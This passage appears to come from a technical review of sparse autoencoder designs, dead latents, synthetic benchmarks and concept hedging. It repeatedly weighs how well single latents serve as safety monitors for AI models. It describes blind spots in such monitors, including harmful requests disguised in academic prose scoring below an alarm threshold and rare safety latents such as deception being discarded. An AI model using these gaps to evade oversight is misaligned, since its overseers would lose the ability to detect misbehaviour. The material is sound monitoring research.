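ReLU and JumpReLU fail in the first column because each latent's receptive field is a half-space, which has only one flat boundary. They pass in the second because the number of active latents can vary, so a ten-dimensional concept can use more latents than a one-dimensional concept. TopK latents compete, which gives each receptive field boundaries on several sides and lets it isolate a cluster with neighbours on both sides. But TopK uses k latents for every token, which may be too many for a simple concept and too few for a complex one.

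Hindupur and colleagues do not analyse Gated or BatchTopK SAEs, so their place in the table is inferred from their formulas. A Gated SAE with tied weights is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE and should share its row. BatchTopK also runs as a JumpReLU SAE after training, with half-spaces as receptive fields and a variable number of active latents, so it belongs in the same row despite its name. Competition between latents during training could still lead BatchTopK to learn different directions from JumpReLU.

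### An encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to handle both properties. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and its score is −λ times the squared distance from the activation to that point, where λ is a learned scale. The sparsemax function then adds the same amount to every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the readings sum to 1.

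Suppose λ = 1 and three prototypes lie at squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0. Sparsemax adds 0.85 to each score and sets negative results to zero, so the readings are (0.65, 0.35, 0). If the squared distances are 0.1, 2.0 and 3.0, the readings are (1, 0, 0). The number of active latents therefore varies with the input. Each receptive field surrounds its prototype instead of extending without limit in one direction.

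This design has drawbacks for a monitor. The readings always sum to 1, so at least one latent fires on every token, even if no prototype is close. A latent also can't fire if its prototype's squared distance from the input exceeds the nearest prototype's by 1/λ or more. A strong concept could therefore hide a faint one, as under TopK. Hindupur and colleagues studied only mutually exclusive concepts, so their experiments do not measure this risk.

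### The four experiments

The separability experiment used six clusters of equal size in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart and alternately 1 and 3 units from the centre. The three outer clusters form a triangle with the inner ones inside it. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 latents on this data at several sparsity levels and scored how well single latents detected each cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one. A straight line can isolate an inner cluster together with just one outer cluster, which would give an F1 of 0.67, so the shape of the receptive field explains only part of the failure. SpaDE reached 1 for both clusters, though it sometimes split a cluster between latents.

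TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, but the test was harsh. The smallest k was 4, although two directions are enough to describe a plane, and Hindupur and colleagues observed that TopK reconstructed all the data using two latents as a shared pair of axes. They did not try k = 1, which produces wedges that could isolate each cluster.

The dimension experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 and about the same total variance. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For example, the six-dimensional cluster needed k = 8, the smallest tested value above 6. The other three designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and explained more than 80% of the variance for nearly all clusters and settings.

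This result concerns reconstruction, which takes more information than raising an alarm. Eight active latents can't specify where an activation lies in a 126-dimensional cluster, but one of them may be enough to show that the activation belongs to the cluster. A low k is therefore a bigger problem for a monitor that must distinguish variants of a complex concept than for one that only detects the concept.

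The third experiment used a small two-layer language model trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity level for each part of speech. TopK needed different values of k to reconstruct different parts of speech well. Hindupur and colleagues reported the older designs' best results from a range of settings but kept SpaDE's settings fixed, which gave the older designs an advantage.

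For natural data, Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from DINOv2, a vision model, for photographs in ten classes. SpaDE had the highest single-latent F1 scores in every class, reaching 1 for tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. Some of its latents responded to parts of objects, such as fins, faces and windows, or to foreground and background. These dictionaries had only 200 latents, which is unusually few for 768-dimensional activations.

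### Tests on pretrained language models

SpaDE's advantage did not carry over to the language models that Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025). They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they found the latent whose readings correlated most strongly with the labels. TopK and a design trained on differences between pairs of activations were among the best SAEs. SpaDE's scores stayed steady as the correlation between two concepts in the training data rose to 0.5, but were not among the highest. Linear probes beat every SAE unless the concepts were almost perfectly correlated.

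Mueller and colleagues had checked that linear probes could detect all of these concepts accurately. A linear probe and a ReLU latent both fire on a half-space, so the latent could in principle have used the probe's boundary. The shape of its receptive field therefore can't explain why the latent did worse. Either training found a different boundary or it divided the concept among several latents. Classifiers limited to a few latents generally needed about ten before their accuracy levelled off, which fits the second explanation.

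The same reasoning applies to any blind spot that a linear probe reveals. The probe has shown that a flat boundary separates the concept well, so the blind spot isn't caused by the concept needing a curved one. The geometric theory matters for concepts that only a more flexible classifier can detect. These may be less common than the toy data suggest, because when activations have thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can often separate a cluster that would be surrounded by others in a plane.

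Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied curved concepts in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the last of which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size. They then mapped which latent responds most strongly around the days of the week. The maps show the biases the theory predicts, with angular regions for TopK and straight boundaries for ReLU with L1.

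On average across the designs and concepts, however, reconstructing a concept took many more latents than the concept had dimensions, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. For the concept of calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some latents that each fired on years sharing a last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

When the seven days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so a single ReLU latent can detect Tuesday. The concept "some day of the week" is harder to detect if unrelated tokens lie in the middle of the circle, because any half-plane that contains all seven days also contains the middle. A monitor could instead use one latent per day and raise an alarm when any of them fires.

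### When several latents cover the concept

The last example suggests that a concept with no adequate latent may still be readable from a group of latents. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out when ReLU latents can separate a concept from everything else, alone or in groups. Their conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which in a plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A single ReLU latent can separate a concept exactly when the concept's hull does not touch the hull of everything else. A group whose members must all fire together can separate it exactly when nothing else lies inside or right at the edge of the concept's hull.

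The inner clusters of the toy data fail the first condition but meet the second. For each inner cluster, several latents can each exclude some of the neighbours, so that only the inner cluster activates all of these latents. Similarly, two latents can detect a concept that lies in the middle of a direction if one fires above the concept's lower limit and the other fires below its upper limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight clusters in a plane. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, and a group of seven reached 0.887. With TopK, F1 rose from 0.441 for one latent to 0.958 for three. These are the best results from ten training runs, so they don't show what one run would typically give.

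Groups of latents helped less on real data. Zhang and colleagues used image embeddings from ten classes and text embeddings of sentences from Yelp reviews with one to five stars. Five ReLU latents raised the F1 for tench from 0.446 to 0.768, but three raised the F1 for one-star reviews only from 0.541 to 0.590. ReLU did best with more than one latent for 13 of the 15 concepts, but a single TopK latent gave the best score with either rule for 12 of the 15. This supports the claim that competition gives TopK latents more useful shapes, which the toy experiment of Hindupur and colleagues did not show.

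The right way to combine latents depends on why the single latent failed. Requiring every latent to fire improves precision but lowers recall. If five latents each catch 90% of cases independently, all five fire on only 59%. Zhang and colleagues found that in very sparse dictionaries, adding latents to a group usually lowered its F1. Raising an alarm when any latent fires improves recall but lowers precision, and it suits a concept that the dictionary has divided into parts.

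A concept can therefore still be monitored when one latent fails, but someone has to find the group of latents that replaces it. Zhang and colleagues chose their groups using labelled examples, which they could also have used to train a probe. Bhalla and colleagues tried to find groups without labels by looking at which latents tend to fire together or exclude each other. They recovered groups for colours, temperature and political bias, but consider the approach unreliable because many latents respond to more than one concept. When nobody has thought to label a concept, a single clear latent is still much easier to find than a group.

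Competition between latents also contributes to absorption. In a TopK dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40, Zhang and colleagues examined the latent that best matched words beginning with S. It did not fire on 682 such tokens, and on 306 of them a latent for the fragment "st" fired instead. In their TopK dictionaries, the general latent usually had a positive pre-activation in such cases, but k other latents had higher ones.

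## Dead latents: theory and counts in trained dictionaries

A TopK latent misses its concept on any token where k other latents score higher. If that happens on every token, the latent is dead and detects nothing. The share of dead latents in trained dictionaries ranges from almost none to more than 99%. Much of that variation comes from the training procedure and the model activations the dictionary is trained on, and less comes from the activation rule than one might expect.

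### Why a dead latent stays dead

A latent gets no gradient on tokens where it is inactive, because a small change to its weights or decoder direction almost always leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A latent that is inactive on every training token therefore keeps its weights. It can become active only if something else changes, such as the shared offset b or the scores of the latents that outrank it.

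*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways a latent can die. Some latents have a negative pre-activation on every input, which any of the five rules turns into zero. Others have positive pre-activations that never rank among the k largest. The second kind is specific to TopK, although a JumpReLU latent that never exceeds its threshold is similar.

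Both can happen before training begins. If μ is the mean activation and w is a latent's row of W, the pre-activation with all constants at zero is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term, the shift, is the same for every token, while the second, the signal, depends on the token. Suppose one number in the activation is always about 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that number has a shift of −10. If w has length 1, the signal has a standard deviation of about 1, so it will almost never lift the pre-activation above zero. If the weight is +0.01 instead, the latent fires on almost every token.

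### Predicting the dead share

Simon and colleagues measure the size of the offset with the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each number in the activation. (The shrinkage ratio γ in the Gated paper is unrelated.) If the rows of W start as random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the latents' shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. A single latent's signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. Over N tokens, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, with C = 4.26 for N = 100,000. A latent never fires if its shift is too negative for even that signal to overcome:

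share never positive = Φ(−C/γ)

Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The factor √d cancels, so the formula doesn't depend on the model's width.

TopK sets a higher bar. When γ is large, shifts differ between latents far more than signals vary between tokens, so nearly the same k latents rank highest every time. To fire, another latent must reach a level that only k of the n shifts exceed, which is t_k standard deviations above zero:

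share never in the top k = Φ(t_k − C/γ), where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42, and the formulas give:

| γ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% (unreliable) |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

The right-hand column includes the latents that are never positive. Its value for γ = 1 is unreliable because the TopK formula assumes that the set of top latents is nearly fixed. In tests on synthetic activations, the formula became accurate only above a γ of about 3. As γ grows, the share of latents that are never positive approaches 50%, because half of all random rows point away from the mean. The share that never reach the top 64 approaches 99.2%, which leaves only 64 latents alive.

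These figures describe a dictionary before training, and they depend on the number of tokens in the test. With a million tokens, C is 4.75, and the predicted share of latents that are never positive at γ = 5 falls from 20% to 17%.

### Tests on real activations

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of latents that were dead at the start of training for 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents that were never positive and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top k. AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure, and one layer of the protein model ESM3 both had a γ of about 15. In both, about 98% of latents were dead at the start, as the formula predicts.

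The formula for latents that are never positive overestimated the number of dead latents in some layers, because real signals have more extreme values than a normal distribution. In one ESM3 layer, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations, instead of the 4.3 expected under a normal distribution. That was enough to activate latents that the formula counts as dead.

Dictionaries for protein and vision models tended to have the highest shares of dead latents. Simon and colleagues could train a dictionary with no dead latents for every language model in the training comparison, so dead latents are not inevitable in language model dictionaries. But these were small models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, and other researchers' dictionaries for larger language models have had many dead latents.

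### Centring and auxiliary losses

If the offset causes these deaths, removing it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues removed it by setting b to the centre of the activations before training. The share of latents dead at the start fell from 83% to nearly zero for ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3.

This method is called mean-centring, but the arithmetic mean can be the wrong centre because a few tokens with very large activations can pull it far from the other activations. In one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, 55% of latents were dead at the start without centring. Subtracting the arithmetic mean raised this to 89%. Subtracting the geometric median instead, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the activations, reduced it to zero.

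The autoencoder can also learn the right b during training, but slowly. In experiments on synthetic activations with γ = 20, outranked latents revived within about 200,000 steps, as the active latents' scores fell. Latents with only negative pre-activations revived only as b moved towards μ, and these latents stayed dead when Simon and colleagues froze b. After two million steps, b had covered about 90% of the distance to μ. With γ at 30 or more, it had covered only 50% to 70%, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead. Unlike the gradient of b, the gradients of the weights grow with the size of the input, so the active latents learn to reconstruct the mean first, which leaves little error for b to correct.

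Other remedies target the dead latents themselves. Resampling periodically reinitializes their weights, aiming them at inputs that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found in the Gated paper that resampling also raised L0, which made training settings harder to compare.

AuxK, the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used, trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. It typically selects the 512 dead latents with the highest pre-activations and gives their loss a weight of 1/32, which adds about 10% to the computation. AuxK applies a ReLU first, so a latent with a negative pre-activation still gets no gradient from it. Simon and colleagues found that it mainly prevents new deaths. Early in training, the scores of active latents fall, some of them below zero, and AuxK keeps more borderline latents positive. In an ESM3 layer with a γ of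 about 8, roughly 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring. At a γ of 30 or more, most dead latents were negative from the start, so AuxK could do less.

Centring still leaves some latents dead. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of the 4,096 principal directions account for 99% of the variance, and latents that don't align with those four rarely reach the top k. With centring, 73% of latents were dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end. Adding whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, left no latents dead at the start.

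The sparsity penalty can kill latents too. Simon and colleagues trained a centred ReLU dictionary for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 that began with no dead latents, but with an L1 weight of 0.1, about 80% were dead by the end of training. With JumpReLU, centring reduced the share of dead latents for the vision model DINOv2-L from 63% to zero. For AlphaFold3 and Evo1, however, JumpReLU eliminated dead latents only with an L0 above 640, ten times the target.

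### Counts in language-model dictionaries

In 2024, dead latents were a major obstacle to training large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% were dead when they trained two million latents on GPT-2 small without any remedy. After they added AuxK and started each latent's encoder pattern parallel to its decoder direction, only 7% were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents for GPT-4. The two figures come from different models and dictionary sizes, so the difference doesn't exactly measure the effect of the remedies.

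In the same year, Anthropic trained a dictionary with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues count roughly 12 million of them as live, which leaves about 65% dead. The GPT-4 dictionary had 7% dead latents but a similar number of live ones, about 15 million. The number of live latents is a better measure of capacity than the dead share.

It is still unclear whether some rules produce more dead latents than others. Gao and colleagues trained ReLU and Gated dictionaries to compare with TopK, and found that these generally had as few dead latents as TopK or fewer. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, by contrast, call latent death unpredictable. Their ReLU dictionaries for Gemma-7B, all with 196,608 latents, include these runs:

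| Layer | L1 weight | Learning rate | L0 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.00075 | 46.4 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.00003 | 0.00075 | 39.1 | 64% |
| 20 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 25.2 | 97% |
| 27 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 27.6 | 98% |

Of two dictionaries trained with slightly different L1 weights, the one with the stronger penalty had almost no dead latents, while most latents were dead in the one with the weaker penalty. For Stable Diffusion, the stronger penalty had more dead latents. Because runs of one design vary this much, a single run of each rule can't show which rule is better.

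Shi and colleagues say that published observations of dead latents in Gated and TopK dictionaries conflict, and they point to several differences between the studies. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave their ReLU dictionaries 50% more latents than their Gated ones to equalise training compute, while Gao and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size. Both studies measured how well the language model still predicted text when reconstructions replaced its activations, but Gao and colleagues also compared squared error.

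The remedies differed as well. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used resampling, while Gao and colleagues used resampling for ReLU and Gated dictionaries on GPT-2 but AuxK for TopK, so they compared combinations of rule and remedy. Gao and colleagues also count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues evaluated their dictionaries on somewhat more than a million, so a rarely active latent could count as alive in the first study and dead in the second.

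*WriteSAE* (2026) compared two dictionaries with 2,048 latents each, trained on the same recurrent state (a running memory) of the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. BatchTopK left 1,732 latents dead and JumpReLU only 16, but L0 was 32 for BatchTopK and about 1,142 for JumpReLU. When more than half of the latents fire on an average input, fewer than half can be dead under any rule. A fair test would use the same L0, number of latents, remedy and test set for both rules. Allowing negative readings may also reduce deaths. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), signed dictionaries with half as many latents as ordinary Gated ones almost always had dead shares that were no higher.

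### Latents that fire too often

At a given L0, live latents must fire more often when more of the dictionary is dead. On average, each live latent fires on a share of tokens equal to L0 divided by the number of live latents. With 8,192 live latents and an L0 of 64, that share is 0.8%. If 98.4% of those latents are dead, the remaining 131 fire on about half of all tokens on average. In the BatchTopK dictionary from *WriteSAE*, the 316 live latents fired on 10% of inputs on average. A large offset in the activations contributes to both dead latents and frequent firing, because latents that point towards the mean fire on almost everything.

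Overactive latents are a problem in other dictionaries too. In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that both JumpReLU and TopK produce latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and often have no clear meaning. A latent that fired independently on 10% of tokens would fire at least once in 99.5% of 50-token messages, so an alarm that uses it would have to rely on how strongly it fires.

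JumpReLU's L0 penalty does nothing to discourage this. If latent i fires on a share ωᵢ of tokens, the average penalty is λ(ω₁ + ω₂ + …), which depends only on the total. One latent that fires on half of all tokens costs 0.5λ, the same as ten latents that each fire on 5%. Smith and colleagues therefore tried a penalty that rises faster for frequent latents:

λ Σ ωᵢ(1 + ωᵢ/ω₀)

With ω₀ = 0.1, the single frequent latent adds 3λ to the penalty and the ten others add 0.75λ in total. The penalty for a latent that fires at a frequency far below ω₀ is almost the same as before.

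They tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries with about 131,000 latents. The new penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents and left the other firing rates largely unchanged, but reconstruction was slightly worse for a given L0. They also scored how well a language model could predict each latent's readings from a written description. A plain average of these scores showed no clear pattern. When they weighted each latent by how often it fires, the new penalty tended to do better than standard JumpReLU, although Gated SAEs did best at low L0. Weighting matters because a dictionary could have a high plain average even if it used most of its latents for particular word pairs and left nearly all of the reconstruction to a few constantly active latents.

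Smith and colleagues do not claim that their penalty is better overall. A reader objected that frequent latents might together represent a real multi-dimensional concept, which the penalty would break into less faithful pieces, and the researchers agreed this was plausible.

A dominant direction in the activations is one structure that could need frequent latents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models in which extremely large values on some tokens caused a single direction to hold between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. They cite earlier work that found pairs of frequent latents pointing in opposite directions along this axis in published dictionaries for Gemma. But a dominant direction doesn't necessarily cause latents to die, since GPT-2 has one and Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents in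 its dictionaries.

The activation rule affects how a dictionary represents this direction. In the TopK dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained, between 38 and 106 latents partly aligned with the direction and reconstructed it together. Almost none of these latents reappeared when they retrained from a different random start. For GPT-2, they identified the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. The share of these with a close match in another run was 5.5% under TopK, 11% under Gated, 11.5% under JumpReLU, 17.5% under BatchTopK and 100% under ReLU with L1. An L1 penalty favours a latent that points exactly along the direction, because several partly aligned latents need larger total readings to reconstruct it.

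Live latents can therefore also represent a model's concepts poorly, even when reconstruction scores are good. One set of dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, where most concepts presumably lie.

### What a dead share means for a rare concept

Dead latents reduce the number of concepts that a dictionary can represent separately, and rare concepts are likely to be dropped first. A latent reduces the average training loss by the error it removes each time it fires, multiplied by how often it fires. Suppose a safety concept appears on one token in a million and its latent removes 4 units of squared error each time, for an average reduction of 0.000004 per token. A latent that divides a common concept more finely might remove only 0.01 units, but on 1% of tokens, for an average reduction of 0.0001. If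 there is room for only one, training favours the finer division because it reduces the loss 25 times as much.

More live latents leave more room for rare concepts, but each latent may have fewer examples to learn from. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training a GPT-4 dictionary grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. A dictionary with ten times as many latents would therefore train on about 4.5 times as many tokens. At the same k, its average latent would fire less than half as many times during training. Gao and colleagues note that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because the number of examples per latent would approach zero.

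The remedies for dead latents could also interfere with rare concepts. If a latent accurately detects something that appears once in 50 million tokens, a rule that classifies latents as dead after 10 million tokens without firing will usually include it. AuxK may then train it on unrelated errors between appearances, and resampling would erase it. Gao and colleagues give one firing in 10 million tokens as a rough lower limit for their dictionaries, although the small weight on AuxK may let some latents fire less often. The relevant frequency is the concept's frequency in the text used to train the dictionary, so a developer can help by adding examples of it.

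The best evidence that preventing dead latents helps a dictionary cover more concepts comes from ESM3. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 biological concepts had a latent with an F1 above 0.7. With 8,192 latents, centring raised the count from 73 to 127. When they instead normalised each activation before training, the dead share fell to about 20%, but the dictionary covered fewer concepts than the untreated one. Reducing deaths therefore doesn't ensure better coverage, and these tests weren't specific to rare concepts.

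The share of dead latents also doesn't show which concepts a dictionary is missing. Most of the dead latents in these experiments were never assigned to a concept, so there is no list of what they would have detected. A dictionary with 65% dead latents may have an excellent latent for deception that a dictionary with no dead latents lacks. To find out whether a dictionary has a latent for a concept, a safety team has to test its latents on labelled examples of that concept.

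That test should include latents that appear dead, since a good latent for a very rare concept can look dead in a small sample. Removing them to save memory could delete the one the monitor depends on.

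## Tests on synthetic data where the true concepts are known

Researchers can use labelled examples to check whether a dictionary has a good latent for one chosen concept, but not to count the concepts it has missed, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model's activations. They therefore make artificial activations from a known list of concept directions, train dictionaries on them, and compare the latents with the list. They can then count every missing concept and every false firing.

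### The SynthSAEBench data

*SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Each concept is a random unit vector, adjusted slightly to reduce overlap. Overlap here means cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A concept's largest overlap with any other concept averages about 0.15. The researchers estimate that a billion concepts in Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much.

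To make each activation, a program first randomly picks which concepts are present. Concept frequencies follow a Zipf-like curve, similar to that of words in a language. The most common concept appears in 40% of activations and the rarest in 1 in 2,000. Weak correlations make some concepts more likely to appear together. Two thirds of the concepts belong to 128 family trees, in which each general concept has four more specific ones below it, down to a depth of three. A specific concept can appear only with its parent and never with a sibling. The program then gives each present concept a strength, typically between 4 and 5, multiplies the concept's direction by that strength, and adds up the results. Activations contain 34 concepts on average.

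The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. At least three quarters of the concepts therefore have no latent of their own under any activation rule. The two main scores don't count these concepts, so a dictionary can score well on both while missing most of the concepts. The F1 score matches each latent to the concept with the most similar direction, measures how well the latent's firings agree with that concept's appearances, and averages over latents. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with concepts one to one and averages the overlap within each pair.

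### Detection scores and the effect of L0

The researchers trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs that used the BatchTopK rule had the best F1, about 0.88. Plain BatchTopK and JumpReLU had nearly equal scores at an L0 of 20 or 25, and ReLU with L1 did worse. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common concepts reached a mean F1 of 0.974, with 98% precision and 97% recall.

Every concept in this data is a single direction, so curved or multi-dimensional concepts can't explain why the dictionaries did worse than the probes. But the comparison favours the probes, because they learned from labels and had a cut-off tuned to maximise F1 for each concept, while a latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

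Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, as expected when more latents fire. On the same data, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that F1 peaks at some L0 and then falls in most designs, while MCC stays high. So at a high L0 the directions are still good, but the latents fire too readily. Raising the monitor's alarm threshold can partly correct this, so for monitoring it is safer to set L0 somewhat too high than too low.

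When the researchers made the strength of each concept vary widely, ReLU with L1 had the highest MCC of all the designs, for reasons they could not explain. But F1 fell for every design, because weak appearances of a concept look like interference from other concepts. At the widest setting, the strengths had a standard deviation of 10 and a mean between 4 and 5 before the program replaced negative values with zero, which left roughly a third of the appearances with no strength. The benchmark's stated definition still counts these as present, although no detector could find them.

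Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of how well an SAE detected concepts. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to reduce the error left by earlier ones, reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 scores. Increasing the overlap between concepts improved their reconstruction but lowered their F1, which suggests that they used accidental overlaps to fit the data.

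### A conflicting result for TopK

*SynthSAEBench* did not test plain TopK. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did so on the same benchmark and found it far ahead. They measured how closely the latents' directions matched the true concepts:

| Design | Score at L0 = 20 | Score at L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
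| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last here, although it was the best design in *SynthSAEBench*. The scores are not directly comparable, because Korznikov and colleagues define recovery as the overlap between a true concept and its closest latent. If they averaged this over all 16,384 concepts, the score includes concepts with no latent.

The metric could explain the low BatchTopK score. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports an MCC of about 0.72 for BatchTopK dictionaries with 4,096 latents trained on nearly the same data. If a quarter of the concepts have an overlap of 0.72 and the rest have a chance overlap of about 0.13, the average over all concepts is 0.28, close to the 0.322 in the table.

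But TopK's score of 0.825 is too high for a dictionary with only 4,096 latents. Learning perfect directions for 4,096 concepts would give an average of only about 0.35, and pointing every latent midway between four concepts would give about 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues used one latent per concept in their own synthetic data and say they kept the same settings here, so the dictionaries probably had at least 16,384 latents. In that case, BatchTopK had enough latents and still failed to find most directions.

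Differences in training may explain the rest. The *SynthSAEBench* researchers tuned JumpReLU for their data, while Korznikov and colleagues reused settings from their own data, which had 3,200 independent concepts in 100 dimensions. When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered 3 concepts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of latents active for each activation leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

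Their data also has much more interference than *SynthSAEBench*. With 20 concepts present in 100 dimensions, overlaps add noise to an absent concept's score with a standard deviation of about √(20/100) = 0.45 times a concept's usual strength, compared with √(34/768) = 0.21 in *SynthSAEBench*. A threshold at half the usual strength would falsely detect 13% of absent concepts in their data and less than 1% in *SynthSAEBench*.

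TopK has a theoretical advantage when interference is heavy. Vafaii and colleagues prove that if concepts overlap, a latent that depends on a single score generally can't give the exact probability that its concept is present. This limit applies to ReLU, JumpReLU, Gated SAEs with tied weights, and BatchTopK with its fixed threshold, but not to TopK, where whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents' scores. Neither study tests whether this difference explains TopK's lead.

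Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's lead is an artefact of simplified data, because TopK did not stand out in their tests on a real language model. Those tests did not measure how well TopK recovered directions, so the question is still open. Testing a TopK dictionary with 4,096 latents, trained with the benchmark's standard settings, would give a fairer comparison. Chanin co-wrote both *SynthSAEBench* and the paper by Vafaii and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement on the other designs is not fully independent.

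### Hedging

The mixing of correlated concepts described earlier is called hedging. It happens when a dictionary has too few latents or can't use enough of them at once.

Suppose "harmful request" and "swearing" have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 when present, and the dictionary has room for only one latent. It can point along "harmful request" or midway between the two:

| Message | Share of messages | Correct latent: reading | Correct latent: squared error | Mixed latent: reading | Mixed latent: squared error |
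|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request only | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Swearing only | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Both | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average error is 0.30 for the correct latent and 0.10 for the mixed one, so training selects the mixed one. An alarm on the correct latent would catch every harmful request with no false alarms. An alarm on the mixed latent that responds to any positive reading also catches every harmful request, but a quarter of its alarms are for harmless swearing. Raising the alarm level to 1 removes the false alarms but misses the polite harmful requests, which are a third of all harmful requests. No alarm level can separate polite harmful requests from harmless swearing because both give a reading of 0.71.

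A low L0 can cause a different failure. Suppose the dictionary has two latents but uses TopK with k = 1. If both directions are correct, one concept goes unreconstructed whenever both are present, and the average error is 0.20. Tilting the swearing latent 38 degrees towards "harmful request" lets it handle messages that contain both, which reduces the error to 0.04. The harmful-request latent then fires only when there is no swearing, so its recall is one third even though its direction is exactly right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that if two concepts sometimes appear together but only one latent can fire, the correct dictionary does not minimise the error.

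Concepts that rarely appear together also cause hedging, but with the opposite sign. If harmful requests are seldom written in academic prose, their latent may acquire a negative component of "academic prose". If that component is −0.5 before the direction is rescaled to length 1, the latent would score 0.89 on a plain harmful request and 0.45 on one in academic prose, so a threshold of 0.6 would miss the second. This hedging lowers the latent's score on harmful requests in an unusual style, including those that someone has deliberately disguised.

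Choosing a better L0 can't remove hedging from a dictionary that is too narrow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries with 25 latents on data with 50 concepts. The best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common concepts present at once. Even at that L0, the latents still mixed in parts of the other 25.

Setting L0 too high also caused mixing in dictionaries with enough latents, but many latents stayed correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. A dictionary whose L0 started at 20 and decreased to the true value of 11 during training learned the correct concepts, but one whose L0 started at 2 and increased to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end.

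Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check for real models, where the true L0 is unknown. It measures the average overlap between the decoder directions of pairs of latents, which increases when latents mix concepts because many of them then share parts of the same concept. In synthetic data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and small groups of latents also detected concepts best at roughly that L0. Many published dictionaries have an L0 below 100. One Gemma curve was nearly flat over a wide range, so the check is better for detecting an L0 that is too low than for finding the best value.

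### Absorption

Absorption causes missed cases but not false alarms. Suppose every harmful request contains a direction h, and requests about weapons also contain a perpendicular direction w. A weapons request then has the activation h + w, and in a correct dictionary both the general latent and the weapons latent fire on it.

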